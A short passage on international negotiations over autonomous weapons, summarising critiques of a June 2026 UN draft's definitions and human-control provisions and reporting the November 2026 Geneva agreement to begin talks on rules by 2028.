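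The draft text before the UN's expert group on these weapons has a similar gap. According to Sari, the June 2026 version covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. It excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Some delegations feared that this would exclude systems whose proposals a person merely rubber-stamps. Sari would address this by defining "select" broadly enough to include finding and identifying targets.

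On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to begin talks aimed at producing rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that they left open whether the rules will be binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, reports that most states favoured a binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from those two countries. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said that military powers had managed to impose many obstacles.

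The June draft calls for human judgement and control but says this need not be constant or direct. Sari criticises it for not specifying which parts of verification a machine may carry out. The draft also asks for systems to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but none of the provisions he quotes mentions an opponent trying to fool them. The negotiators could add a duty to test against such opponents, and the American directive already has suitable wording.
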